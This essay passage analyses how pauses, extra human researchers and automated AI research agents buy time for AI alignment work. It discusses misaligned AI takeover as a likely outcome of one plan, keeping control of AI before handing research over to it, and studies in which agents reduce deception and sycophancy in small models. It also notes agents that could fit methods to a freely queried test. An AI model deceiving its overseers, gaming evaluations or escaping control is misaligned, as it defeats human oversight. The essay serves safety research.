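Most of these proposals need governments to act. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, sorted plans into lettered categories by how much lead time they would give developers to work on safety. *AI 2040* uses the same letters. The table converts each plan's lead time into researcher-years, assuming the field stays at 1,000 people.

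| Plan | Time for safety | Where the time comes from | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | More than 25 years | A shutdown of AI development | More than 25,000 |
| A | About 10 years | A deal between the United States and China | 10,000 |
| B | Between A and C | Government action, possibly including sabotage of rivals | Between A and C |
| C | Part of a 1–12 month lead | The leading company's head start | At most 83–1,000 |
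| D | Almost none | Safety staff who can't stop their company from racing | Close to 0 |

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a more detailed version of Plan C by Greenblatt and a co-author. In this version, a responsible company has a lead of one to 12 months and is willing to spend most of it on safety. The company keeps developing its AI until the AI could take over both AI research and safety work if it were aligned. Then the company pauses, works on making the AI trustworthy, and hands the research over to it. The company can't spend the whole lead on the pause, because the AI also needs time to proceed safely after the handover.

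Even the full 12 months would be far too short for people alone to solve a deep problem, and Greenblatt and his co-author don't claim otherwise. They think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C. The plan is stated in calendar time, but its value comes from the AI labor the company can fit into that time. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that long global pauses will be hard to achieve, and he likewise thinks that with a short delay, success depends heavily on whether developers can safely automate alignment research.

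### Weighing safety against the deaths that a delay costs

Bostrom also counts calendar time, but mainly for the harm done by delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that an aligned superintelligence could prevent most deaths from aging and disease. On that assumption, a month of delay means about five million lives lost, and a decade about 620 million.

He starts from the interests of people alive today. Suppose they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would raise their life expectancy at any risk of extinction below 97%. The more relevant choice is how long to wait while researchers make AI safer.

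A person with 40 years of life expectancy left has about a 2.5% chance of dying during each year of waiting. If a launch now has an 80% chance of going well, a year's delay lowers that person's chance of living to see a good outcome by roughly 2 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by at least that much. If the risk starts at 50% and safety research cuts it by a tenth of its current level each year, then under Bostrom's basic assumptions the best time to launch is after a little over nine years, when the risk is about 19%. Most of his results also call for a delay of less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

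Labor and depth affect this calculation only through the rate at which risk falls. If twice as many researchers could make risk fall twice as fast, the best wait in the example would be seven and a half years, with the risk at launch near 10%. If the research is a chain of steps that extra people can't speed up, doubling the field changes neither the best wait nor the risk at launch. The calculation also assumes a steady rate, which fits many small improvements better than a chain whose benefit comes only with its last step.

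Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress vary. He expects safety research to go fastest once AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers can then study the real system and get its help.

| Stage | Safety progress | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | Moderate | Until AGI arrives |
| Just after AGI arrives | Very rapid | Weeks to months |
| Next | Fast | About a year |
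| After the easier problems run out | Moderate again | Several years |
| From then on | Very slow | Indefinite |

With these stages, the best pause after AGI arrives often lasts between a few months and a few years. It can even make sense to speed up before AGI and then pause, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his cases, AGI is five years away by default, and the best policy is to launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

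The stages are assumed rather than measured. The advice to hurry toward AGI depends on researchers learning more in a year with the finished system than in several years without it. If they first need to work through a long sequence of theory, hurrying takes away time they could have spent on it, and the few months of rapid progress may come too soon to help.

Bostrom also leaves out the interests of people who don't exist yet, and including them would favor longer delays. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he was not defending this stance as the correct one. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nonetheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Someone who gives great weight to future generations could accept all of Bostrom's assumptions about safety research and still want a much longer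 pause.

### A month now or a month later

Critics of an early pause say it uses up time when time is least useful. Tom Davidson thinks pausing shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 would have achieved almost nothing useful. McAleese counted 522 technical safety staff that year, so a six-month pause would have supplied about 260 researcher-years. Researchers would have spent them on much weaker models, with little help from AI.

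The table uses Kokotajlo's figures to compare an early month, with today's 1,000 researchers, to a late month, which could have a billion AI researchers who think 100 times as fast.

| | A month now | A month with Kokotajlo's AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | 83 researcher-years | 8.3 billion researcher-years |
| Progress on a chain with no waiting | 1 month | 100 months |
| Progress if a tenth of each step is waiting | 1 month | About 9 months |
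| Progress if half of each step is waiting | 1 month | About 2 months |

For a large, shallow problem, the later month is worth vastly more. For a deep one, it may be worth 100 times as much or only twice as much, depending on how fast the AI researchers work rather than how many there are. The effect of speed is an extreme form of Grace's 2013 argument, with each researcher getting far more done before a deadline.

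The comparison assumes that the AI researchers are aligned. Developers who wait until AI is this capable before they pause also have to keep control of it in the meantime. Greenblatt and his co-author recommend pausing earlier if methods for controlling AI won't work at that level of capability, though they would accept some extra danger before the pause to leave more time for the handover. They also see little downside to slowing down early if Chinese companies make progress mainly by copying stolen American models, because an American company that slowed down would slow its competitors too and keep most of its lead.

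Writers disagree about whether an early pause would make a later one less likely. *AI pause the case for ASAP*, on Katja Grace's blog worldspiritsockpuppet, lists the reasons she often hears for waiting: later AI would help more with safety research, and today's models aren't dangerous yet. People also seem to assume a limited supply of "pausing credit", or fear that the public will turn against AI safety if a pause comes and no danger appears. Grace finds all of this very questionable. Bostrom takes the worry about a backlash more seriously, and lists pausing too early among the ways a pause could do harm. Davidson thinks a pause today might make another one more likely by setting a precedent, or less likely if people see nothing useful come of it.

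If there is such a limit, the value of an early pause depends on how much it would shorten a later one. Suppose that a six-month pause now would shorten a later pause by one month. For a chain in which half of each step is waiting, the later month is worth only about two months now, so the early pause is the better choice. If waiting takes up a tenth of each step, the later month is worth about nine months now, and the early pause is the worse choice. No one has measured how much of alignment research is waiting, and no one knows whether governments will tolerate only a fixed amount of pausing.

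Developers could also slow down instead of stopping or racing. Davidson suspects that, for the same total delay, a slowdown is better than a complete stop because researchers can deal with problems as they arise. With a new model every two years, they would have five generations to study over ten years, rather than only the one they started with in a ten-year freeze. *We're not ready*, an earlier essay on pausing, similarly proposes small increases in scale, with a pause after each if needed, and suggests the whole sequence could plausibly last decades. Gradual scaling would help most with a problem whose next step needs a stronger model, provided each increase is small enough for developers to notice danger in time.

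Time now may be best spent on work that has to be done before AI can help. Carlsmith argues that people can automate alignment research only if they can evaluate what the AI produces, and that conceptual work is especially hard to evaluate. Suppose a reliable way to check conceptual work takes three years to develop, and AI that can do such work arrives in two. A one-year pause now would let people finish the method in time. Without it, the company would have a billion AI researchers whose conceptual work nobody could check, and would have to spend the first year of any later pause finishing the method.

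## What do more researchers buy?

Without a pause, the usual way to get more alignment work done before very capable AI arrives is to add people. Some researchers also accept that their work brings AI closer, because they think it advances alignment more than it advances AI. Nate Soares built a toy model in 2022 to explain why he thinks this tradeoff usually does more harm than good.

### A thousand person-years

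In the model, aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that people can work on at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each. These four can also run at the same time, but each takes at least 25 years no matter how many people work on it.

The 180 short pieces would take 180 people five years, or 900 person-years. Soares thought 1,800 people over ten years was more realistic, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. That is 18,000 person-years, of which 900 are useful. The chain time is 25 years, so by the scheduling bounds the field can use 1,000/25 = 40 people before the long pieces become the limit. Four of them would work on the long pieces while the other 36 did five short pieces each. Hiring more than 40 people would not finish the work sooner.

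Suppose AI is 26 years away, so the forty finish with a year to spare. If somebody's research brings AI two years closer, a loss Soares calls a "death sentence", each long piece has had only 24 of its 25 years of work when AI arrives. Alignment fails, even if the same research also completed all 900 person-years of short work.

The next table changes only the length of the four long pieces. It assumes that the field has enough people for the short work if nobody makes the trade.

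| Each long piece takes | No trade, AI in 26 years | Trade, AI in 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 16 years to spare | 14 years to spare |
| 20 years | 6 years to spare | 4 years to spare |
| 25 years | 1 year to spare | 1 year short |
| 30 years | 4 years short | 6 years short |

The trade turns success into failure only if the long pieces take between 24 and 26 years. If they take less, the field still succeeds, and if they take more, it would have failed without the trade too. If the long pieces take ten years, the trade can even let a small field succeed where it would otherwise have failed. Twenty people would finish only about half of the short pieces in 26 years, but if the short work is done for them as part of the trade, they finish everything in ten.

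Soares's conclusion therefore depends on the chain time he assumed, and nobody knows the real one. Suppose that the long pieces could take anything from 5 to 45 years, with every length equally likely. If the field is sure to have enough people, the trade lowers its chance of success from 52.5% to 47.5%. The trade becomes worth making once the chance of a labor shortage passes about 10%. That is a low threshold, but the calculation assumes a very favorable trade, which delivers 90% of all the work in exchange for two years.

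The toy model also makes success all or nothing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) instead describes an AI laboratory whose safety research gradually lowers the danger from every later AI model. At the paper's fitted productivity, a laboratory that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the danger every 2.9 months. Losing two years would then mean about eight fewer halvings, even though the calculation has no long chain. But the paper stresses that nobody knows how productive safety research is. If a halving took five years, losing two years would raise the danger by only about a third. Extra research effort can also make up for lost time in a gradual model, whereas Soares's long pieces rule that out.

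### Two units of alignment for one of capabilities

The argument Soares was answering is a form of differential technological development. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) defines this as the idea that humanity should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up those that make it safer. Nielsen traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. For a single project, the argument is that research is good on balance if it yields, say, two units of alignment progress for each unit of AI capabilities progress.

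To see what the ratio leaves out, take one researcher-year as the unit, and suppose that 1,000 people work on alignment and 10,000 on making AI more capable. A project adds two researcher-years to alignment and one to capabilities. If a shortage of labor limits both efforts, alignment finishes about 18 hours sooner (2/1,000 of a year) and AI arrives about 53 minutes sooner (1/10,000 of a year). The results are quite different if something other than labor limits either effort.

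| | AI development is short of labor | AI development is waiting on its own chain |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment is short of labor** | Alignment gains 18 hours, AI gains 53 minutes | Alignment gains 18 hours, AI gains nothing |
| **Alignment is waiting on its chain** | Alignment gains nothing, AI gains 53 minutes | Neither gains anything |

The ratio is two to one in all four cells. In the lower-left cell, the project only does harm, and Soares thinks most such projects belong there. Even at a hundred to one, a project in that cell would still only do harm, because the extra alignment labor wouldn't help finish alignment sooner.

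One reader of Soares asked whether he had a similar model for building unaligned AI. If that also needs serial work, a project brings AI closer mainly by advancing the serial part, and alignment researchers who contribute only to the parallelizable part do little damage. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* supports this possibility. It says that the big ideas behind AI depend heavily on a few great thinkers, "with sequential bottlenecks between many insights", and claims, without much confidence, that humanity doesn't yet have all the ideas it needs. But developers have so far made AI more capable piecemeal, which suggests the left-hand column. Soares seems to expect the same, since his account of AI development includes no long serial chain that could absorb the extra labor.

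The same reasoning explains why Soares makes an exception for agent foundations, even where it might advance capabilities. He also thinks researchers in that area are less likely to publish results that speed up AI.

### How much calendar time does one project use up?

Two years is a lot of time to lose to one project. In a related forum discussion, someone estimated that one bright doctoral student leaving the race would have about zero effect. A reply pointed out that most people's expected effect on solving alignment is also about zero, so the comparison is between two very small numbers, and neither can be dismissed just for being small.

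From 2017 to 2020, Christiano worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI later used it for ChatGPT. Christiano's wild guess is that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days. A critic thought that ChatGPT had attracted about $10 billion in extra investment in AI, mostly because of RLHF. In a reply under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano estimated that a 2–5% increase in total investment might bring AGI one or two weeks closer, and that the overall effect of the ChatGPT release was one to four weeks.

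The toy model equates two years of calendar time with 900 person-years, or one day with about 1.2 person-years. To make up for three lost days, a project would have to add about four person-years of alignment work, roughly what Christiano alone put in at OpenAI over that period. So the toy model's exchange rate may not be far from that of real projects. But the person-years count only if alignment needs the work and would otherwise have lacked it, and Christiano himself says that RLHF was bound to come sooner or later.

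Christiano's estimates and his critic's are both guesses, and Christiano had a stake in the answer because he was defending his own work. Even if he is right that the losses are small, twenty-six releases that each took away four weeks would use up the two years in Soares's example.

### If nobody can tell which pieces are long

Soares's advice to protect serial time assumes that people can recognize serial work. One reader objected that this requires an all-knowing manager who assigns researchers to problems, and that the distinction between serial and parallel work doesn't hold without one. The toy model can show how much this matters.

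Suppose the 184 pieces look alike at the start. Each researcher picks one at random, finishes it, and then picks another. AI is 26 years off, so all four long pieces have to start within the first year. With 40 researchers, the chance that they do is about 0.2%. With 160 it is 57%, and with 184 it is certain, because every piece starts at once.

So a field that can't identify its long pieces needs more than four times as many people to finish on time as one that can. The extra researchers make it more likely that somebody starts on the right step early, though they don't shorten any step. An early start matters a lot when the slack is one year. This is a reason to want a larger field even if Soares is right about the long pieces, but only if the newcomers spread out. If they all choose work that gives quick results, the long pieces start as late as before.

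### Learning from stronger models

In an imaginary dialogue, Soares has a capabilities researcher argue that alignment will be easier with a misaligned AI to study. The researcher says there may be few calendar years left by then, but far more researcher-years, because the best minds will want to work on the problem. Soares doubts this and says it wouldn't be enough even if true. In his model, 10,000 people working for five years would supply fifty times the labor that alignment needs, but each long piece of the work would be only a fifth done.

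But a more capable system might advance the long pieces themselves. Christiano made this kind of case for RLHF. He argued that researchers find it hard to work on the more difficult alignment problems until someone has put basic solutions into practice. Some of the later methods he considers promising, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, build directly on RLHF. If he is right, RLHF was an early step in the chain, and developing it sooner could bring the later steps forward too.

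We can test this reply with the toy model. With one year of slack, research that reduces the available time by two years does no damage if it shortens all four long pieces by at least a year each. Shortening three isn't enough, so the research still does damage if the fourth is pure theory that gains nothing from better models.

Another alignment researcher compared hurrying toward advanced systems to having the whole field hibernate until they arrive. The field will get to study those systems either way, but rushing gives up the work it could have done in the meantime. The comparison holds as long as researchers have useful work to do now. It is weaker for a chain of research that is stuck until a better model arrives, because getting that model sooner loses little. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* adds that later safety research may be more productive and that its results have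 less time to go out of date, so some labor is worth more close to the deadline.

### Do alignment researchers "stack"?

Soares has a second reason to doubt that hiring saves much time. He says researchers "stack" if quadrupling a team of highly skilled people lets them finish in about a quarter of the time, which corresponds to a *λ* of 1 in the growth equation. In his experience, leading alignment researchers don't stack. Each new one with a strong vision pursues a new direction. He saw no synergy between the programs of Yudkowsky and Christiano, and thought that adding John Wentworth, another theorist, didn't really speed up either. He had tried several ways to get such people to lead research in the same direction, but none had worked.

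Soares illustrates the worry with what he calls a "crappy toy model", in which every leading researcher's path succeeds after 30 years of study. The field then finishes 30 years after the first leader began, no matter how many others join. He also thinks that research partners and support staff can make one leader about twice as fast, so in this model a few good assistants for the first leader would save about 15 years.

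Several readers objected that paths differ in length and that the field needs only one to work. Suppose each path is equally likely to take 20 or 40 years. One path takes 30 years on average. With two, the shorter one takes 20 years unless both are long, so the average time until the first is finished falls to 25 years. With three paths it is 22.5 years, and with ten it is almost 20.

One reader assumed instead that a path has the same chance of succeeding in any month, however long somebody has been on it. If each path takes 30 years on average, the first success among *n* paths then takes an average of 30/*n* years, as if the researchers' work added up perfectly (last column of the table). In the third column, the average is still 30 years per path, but every path takes at least 10 years, followed by a wait that averages 20.

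| Independent paths | Every path takes 30 years | 10-year minimum | No minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| 5 | 30 | 14 | 6 |
| 10 | 30 | 12 | 3 |
| 100 | 30 | 10.2 | 0.3 |

The no-minimum case can't be right for large numbers, because it implies that a hundred newcomers would solve alignment in under four months. With a minimum, most of the time saved comes from the first few extra paths. Going from one path to five saves 16 years, and going from ten to a hundred saves less than two.

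Another reply concerned the quality of results rather than their speed. If outcomes are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few attempts are worth far more than all the others, additional attempts keep raising the value of the best one. The reader who argued this had once simulated it and found that the best result grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. That requires a very heavy tail. If the share of attempts worth more than *x* falls as 1/*x*^1.1, ten times as many attempts make the best one about eight times as good. If it falls as 1/*x*², they make it only about three times as good. The same reader conceded that Soares's point still holds if every attempt needs some minimum time to pay off.

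The table also assumes that every path can succeed and that the paths are independent. If a hundred researchers follow variations on five basic ideas, the field may have only five paths, and the third column gives 14 years instead of 10.2. If only one path in ten works, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% with ten paths and nearly 100% with a hundred. Adding researchers then mainly raises the chance of success, which may matter more than saving a few years when the field doesn't know which idea is right.

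Soares's evidence for the claim itself is thin, because he was describing a handful of theorists, several of whom had become prominent for having distinctive ideas. Some readers blamed the field's habits, arguing that alignment forums reward people for inventing their own framework, while academic journals expect authors to build on earlier work. Employers also behave as if many researchers do stack. In late 2025 MATS, a nonprofit that trains alignment researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organizations most wanted "iterators", who quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda. Most expected people who create new agendas to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work. If they are right, the human researchers the field most needs will increasingly be the kind that Soares says stack least.

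### How long does it take to train a researcher?

New researchers also need time before they can contribute, whatever the hiring budget. Applications for the next MATS program were due by September 6, 2026, and the program runs for 12 weeks, from January 19 to April 10, 2027 (MATS, 2026). Fellows may then apply for a further 6 to 12 months, which about 80% of recent applicants received, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026* (2026). A fellow who gets this extension finishes between October 2027 and April 2028, about 13 to 19 months after the application deadline.

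That may not be long enough to produce an independent researcher. Organizations told MATS that three-month projects often don't show whether someone can work independently or does well only under close supervision. Neel Nanda, who runs the team at Google DeepMind that studies how AI models work internally, considers research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, one of the hardest skills to learn. He writes in *My Research Process* that researchers can find out within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, but finding out whether an idea was good can take months. If it takes six months per idea, someone who pursues one idea at a time finds out about ten in five years. Mentors can pass on what they learned from earlier ideas, and AI also helps. Nanda answered "Oh, so much" when Rob Wiblin asked whether language models let juniors reach the frontier faster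 than four years earlier.

Alumni survey data from MATS (2026) give a rough idea of how long results take to appear. Among the 106 of 123 respondents with cohort data, about 77% of those from the older cohorts had published something since the program, compared with 36% of those from the two most recent. Both percentages are probably too high, because people chose whether to answer and reported their own publications. The gap between older and newer cohorts is more informative, though the cohorts may also differ in other ways.

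Applicants are plentiful, but people who can supervise them are scarce. About 2,200 people applied for some 120 places in the summer 2026 MATS program, which had around 100 mentors. MATS has since moved to three programs a year. A fellow is guaranteed only an hour of meetings a week, far less than the full month of training that Brooks allowed for in his late software project. But new employees need guidance for much longer than a fellowship lasts, and each senior researcher can mentor only a few before the quality drops. Organizations respond by hiring people who need little supervision. Of 69 openings at eight AI safety organizations that *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted in June, 6% were open to people early in their careers and 46% had an explicitly senior title. The count covers only advertised jobs, and organizations often fill senior posts through personal contacts.

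Training mentors is therefore also a serial process, because today's mentors have to train the next ones. Suppose each mentor can train one new mentor every three years. A hundred mentors would become 200 after three years, 400 after six and 800 after nine. More money could bring in experienced scientists from other fields, which would shorten the first round of training, but it can't make the third round start before the second has finished.

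Training time also limits what recruits can do before a deadline. In Soares's model, if AI is 26 years off, a recruit who needs two years of training has 24 years left. That is too short for a 25-year piece of work, so people who are already trained have to take those. Each recruit can finish four short pieces rather than five, so the field needs 45 recruits to do the work of 36 trained researchers. If AI is five years off and training takes a year and a half, a recruit can't finish even one of the model's short pieces.

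## What do automated researchers buy?

An automated researcher is an AI agent that proposes ideas, runs experiments and revises its approach with little human direction. A new human recruit may need a year or more of training, but a new copy of the agent is already trained. More copies add researcher-hours, faster thinking shortens each step, and better judgment may remove some steps.

### One step, worked through

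Suppose one step on the longest chain takes a researcher 12 months, of which nine are spent thinking (including planning and writing code) and three waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 30 times as fast needs 0.3 months for the thinking. The experiments still take three months, so the whole step takes 3.3 months, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would make the step only four times as fast.

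Waiting for experiments took up a quarter of the step before the speed-up and takes up about nine tenths of it afterward. If experiments took half as long, a human researcher would save an eighth of the total time, while the AI would save almost half.

More copies and better judgment can also help, depending on what the step involves. Suppose the 12 months consist of three attempts, each with three months of thinking and a one-month experiment, and only the third works.

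| Who does the step | Time taken | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one attempt after another | 12 months | None |
| Three people, all three attempts at once | 4 months | 3 times |
| One fast AI, one attempt after another | 3.3 months | 3.6 times |
| Three fast AIs, all three attempts at once | 1.1 months | 10.9 times |
| One fast AI that tries the right approach first | 1.1 months | 10.9 times |

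In the last two rows, extra copies shorten the step as much as good judgment does, but they run three experiments instead of one. A thousand copies would be no faster than three. If nobody could have thought of the third attempt without seeing the first two fail, extra copies would not help, and the step would again take 3.3 months.

Judgment can also shorten the chain of steps. Four 12-month steps take a person 48 months and the fast AI 13.2 months. If the AI finds a method that makes one step unnecessary, it finishes in 9.9 months.

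### How forecasters turn copies and speed into progress

The best-known estimates of these gains concern research that makes AI more capable. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, imagines a leading company that runs 200,000 copies of an AI in March 2027. The scenario treats them as equal to 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times human speed. But the company's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because coding is just one part of research.

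Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) make a similar estimate in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, in which coding that is about 100 times faster speeds up research about five times. If nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would give that result only if coding took up 81% of research time. They expect much of the gain to come from reorganizing the work. Companies now divide their chips among several teams, partly because the chips would otherwise sit idle while a single team wrote code. *Takeoff Forecast* estimates that giving the best team all the chips instead of a fifth of them would make it only about 1.5 times as fast today. Once coding takes almost no time, the same change might make the team five times as fast, since it could start each experiment soon after the last one finished.

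They then consider AI that can do the whole research job, again at 30 times human speed and with 30 times as many workers.

| Change | Effect on the pace of research | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 times | Informal surveys about computing power |
| 30 times as many workers | 3 times | Brainstorming |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 times | A survey of eight people in the industry |
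| The workers are less varied | Roughly halved | A guess |
| All of these | About 26 times | Range of 8 to 139 |

Working 30 times as fast gives only a sevenfold speed-up because the computing power stays the same, leaving a thirtieth as much for each hour of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this shortage cuts the pace to 22% of what it would otherwise be, and 22% of 30 is about 7. For the 12-month step to go seven times as fast, waiting would have to take up 11% of the time instead of 25%. The threefold gain from copies corresponds to a *λ* of about 0.32, well below most of the values economists use.

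These figures are educated guesses. Another of their methods multiplied a longer list of separate gains and gave 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. The AI Futures Project replaced the whole model in December 2025.

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compare three imaginary companies. All three have the same total computing power, equal to running one H100, a common AI chip, for 10 million years. The labor row is each company's time multiplied by its number of staff.

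| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | A mix, as at such companies now | Among the 100 best in the world |
| Labor in researcher-years | 15 | 4,000 | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp stands for a company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one. Most readers would expect SlowCorp to get much less done than NormalCorp, and Greenblatt guesses at least ten times less. If so, it would be odd for the much larger jump from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp to make little difference. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would get about 20 times as much done as NormalCorp, with 2,500 times as much labor.

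Greenblatt assumes an exponent of 0.3 for the growth from 4,000 to 200,000 workers to account for people getting in one another's way, so 50 times as many workers produce only about 3.2 times the progress. Speed and quality would then have to supply the remaining factor of six. In a comment on *Slow corporations*, one participant called 0.4 about the lowest exponent they had heard of, though Putnam's equation for software projects implies 0.2. The same person doubted that models of dependency graphs would add much. That doubt may be fair for AI capabilities, where a company can make progress in many directions, but it is less fair for a single result that a safety argument requires.

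The two estimates, 26 and 20, aren't independent of each other, because Lifland worked on both and AutomatedCorp's size and speed come mostly from *AI 2027*.

*Slow corporations* also leaves out a difficulty that matters for alignment. Taken literally, AutomatedCorp's 50 years would leave time for a five-year training run. In reality the run would have to finish in a tenth of a year, on 50 times as many chips, and Greenblatt asks readers to assume that this works. Some experiments can't be compressed like this. One commenter argued that the number of experiments near the largest scale may limit progress even in capabilities, since nobody could have invented reasoning models by studying something as small as GPT-2. Greenblatt answered that the company could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments close to that size, giving up a little over four years' worth of algorithmic progress.

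### Nine agents and two people

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported how much a team of agents could do on a real alignment problem. In the problem, a weak AI model labels examples, and researchers try to train a stronger model well using only those imperfect labels. This stands in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The score is how far training moves the strong model from its weak teacher's performance (0%) to the performance it would reach with correct labels (100%).

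Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best method closed 23% of the gap on a test of predicting which of two chat answers people prefer. Nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, then closed 97% of the gap in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000. The table assumes that the two researchers worked eight hours a day.

| Measure | Two people | Nine agents |
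|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 7 days | 5 days |
| Labor | About 112 hours, or 0.06 researcher-years | 800 hours, or 0.4 researcher-years |
| Two-hour training runs that would fit one after another | 84 | 60 |
| Share of the gap closed | 23% | 97% |

The agents saved two days and did about seven times as much work, so labor explains more of the difference than calendar time does. Each training run took less than two hours, and the third row counts how many of the longest runs would fit if runs continued through the night. By that count, the people had more room than the agents for a long chain of experiments, but two people can't plan, start and interpret runs around the clock. Wen and colleagues don't report how many experiments in a row built on one another, so the serial depth of the agents' solution is unknown.

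The comparison favors the agents in some ways. The people only tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also started with the people's code, so their five days of work came after the people's seven, and both came after the work of preparing the data and the scoring system. The agents could have their predictions scored as often as they liked, which made it easier to fit a method to the test.

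Part of the gain came from how the team divided the work. Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Another nine agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that their final score was a little under 69%, almost triple the people's. Both teams had the same number of agents, so extra copies were worth more when somebody kept them from repeating one another. But Anthropic ran only one team of each kind, and luck could account for some of the gap.

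The agents' judgment also mattered. In earlier trials, they did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow. When they could choose their own approach, they tested the assumption behind an idea with quick, small experiments and ran the full training only if it held. This shortens a step by avoiding long experiments that would have failed. Anthropic suggests that making many attempts might also compensate for a lack of research taste, as in the row of the earlier table where three AIs make all the attempts at once.

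The methods worked less well elsewhere. The best one closed 94% of the gap on mathematics problems and 47% on coding problems. The second closed 75% on mathematics and made coding worse. When the researchers tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to Wen and colleagues it had closed 78% of the original gap. Nobody reported trying the 97% method on a production model. The test covered one idea and a simple way of scoring answers, so it is weak evidence about whether such methods can transfer. But it does mean that at least one more step is needed to get from a good score on small models to a method that a company can use.

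### Half-hour experiments

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten known problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read the results so far, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, and post the score to a shared forum.

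Forty-eight hours contain 96 half-hours, so no chain of experiments could have had more than 96 rounds. This limit applies to the whole team as well as to each agent, because no agent can build on a result before it exists. The practical limit was lower, since the agents also needed time to think and scoring could take up to about half an hour. They tried around 160 methods per problem, or about 32 per agent. The longest chain of methods that depended on one another could have been much shorter than that.

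By the study's own measures, the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect safety score, depending on the problem. The chosen methods also helped on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems from 28 people, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, though this ranged from almost zero to 14.5 hours. On the four problems where a human idea improved safety without damaging the model's general abilities, the average was 8.6 hours.

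The people never saw a result and could not revise their ideas. The agents had time for up to 12 training runs in a row in 6.4 hours, and the five of them worked 32 hours in total. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method used the same basic mechanism and differed mainly in refinements. So the agents may have won because they could try something, see the score and try again. Their result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores per problem, which makes it look somewhat better than it was. Chen and colleagues accept these limits and take the comparison to support a division of work in which people choose what to measure, agents search for methods, and people refine the most promising ones.

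Giving the agents human ideas to start from made no clear difference. Assigning a different human idea to each of five agents didn't help either, although different starting points had helped a great deal in April. The April starting points were vague directions rather than specific proposals. The August agents also had a survey of existing research, which may have given them enough ideas. So far, the evidence that assigning different directions helps comes from only one problem.

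The forum allowed the agents to work as a team, which may have helped. In a small test, Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy experiment without it, and the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. A forum lets every agent start from the best result so far, whereas five agents that can't read one another's results are five separate chains, each of which has to discover everything for itself. The forum is a small example of the tools that could raise Trammell's ceiling on useful parallel effort. But each figure comes from a single run. In a similar test of the literature survey, the run with everything included closed 29.4% of the gap, and the six-point difference between that and 23.3% is about as large as the forum's apparent effect.

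A final experiment came closer to production than April's attempt. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Each solution took roughly an hour, so feedback was still fast. The experiment measured only the ten problems the agent was trying to fix, whereas the released version had to meet many other requirements.

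Chen and colleagues warn that these speeds may not last. Some failures may appear only when an AI has worked on a task for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. If each round took two days instead of half an hour, a 48-hour project would fit only one round. The 32 rounds that an average agent completed would take 64 days, however many copies ran. Capabilities might then improve faster than alignment, because capabilities researchers would still get quick feedback.

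One proposed remedy is a model that predicts whether a method will work before anyone runs the experiment. If its predictions were reliable, agents could skip many of the long runs. This improvement in judgment would matter far more when experiments take two days than when they take half an hour.

### Can thousands of agents compress months into hours?

Wen and colleagues write that thousands of agents working in parallel could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours. In hours of labor, this is easily true. Ten people working for three months put in about 5,000 hours, and 5,000 agents can match that in one hour.

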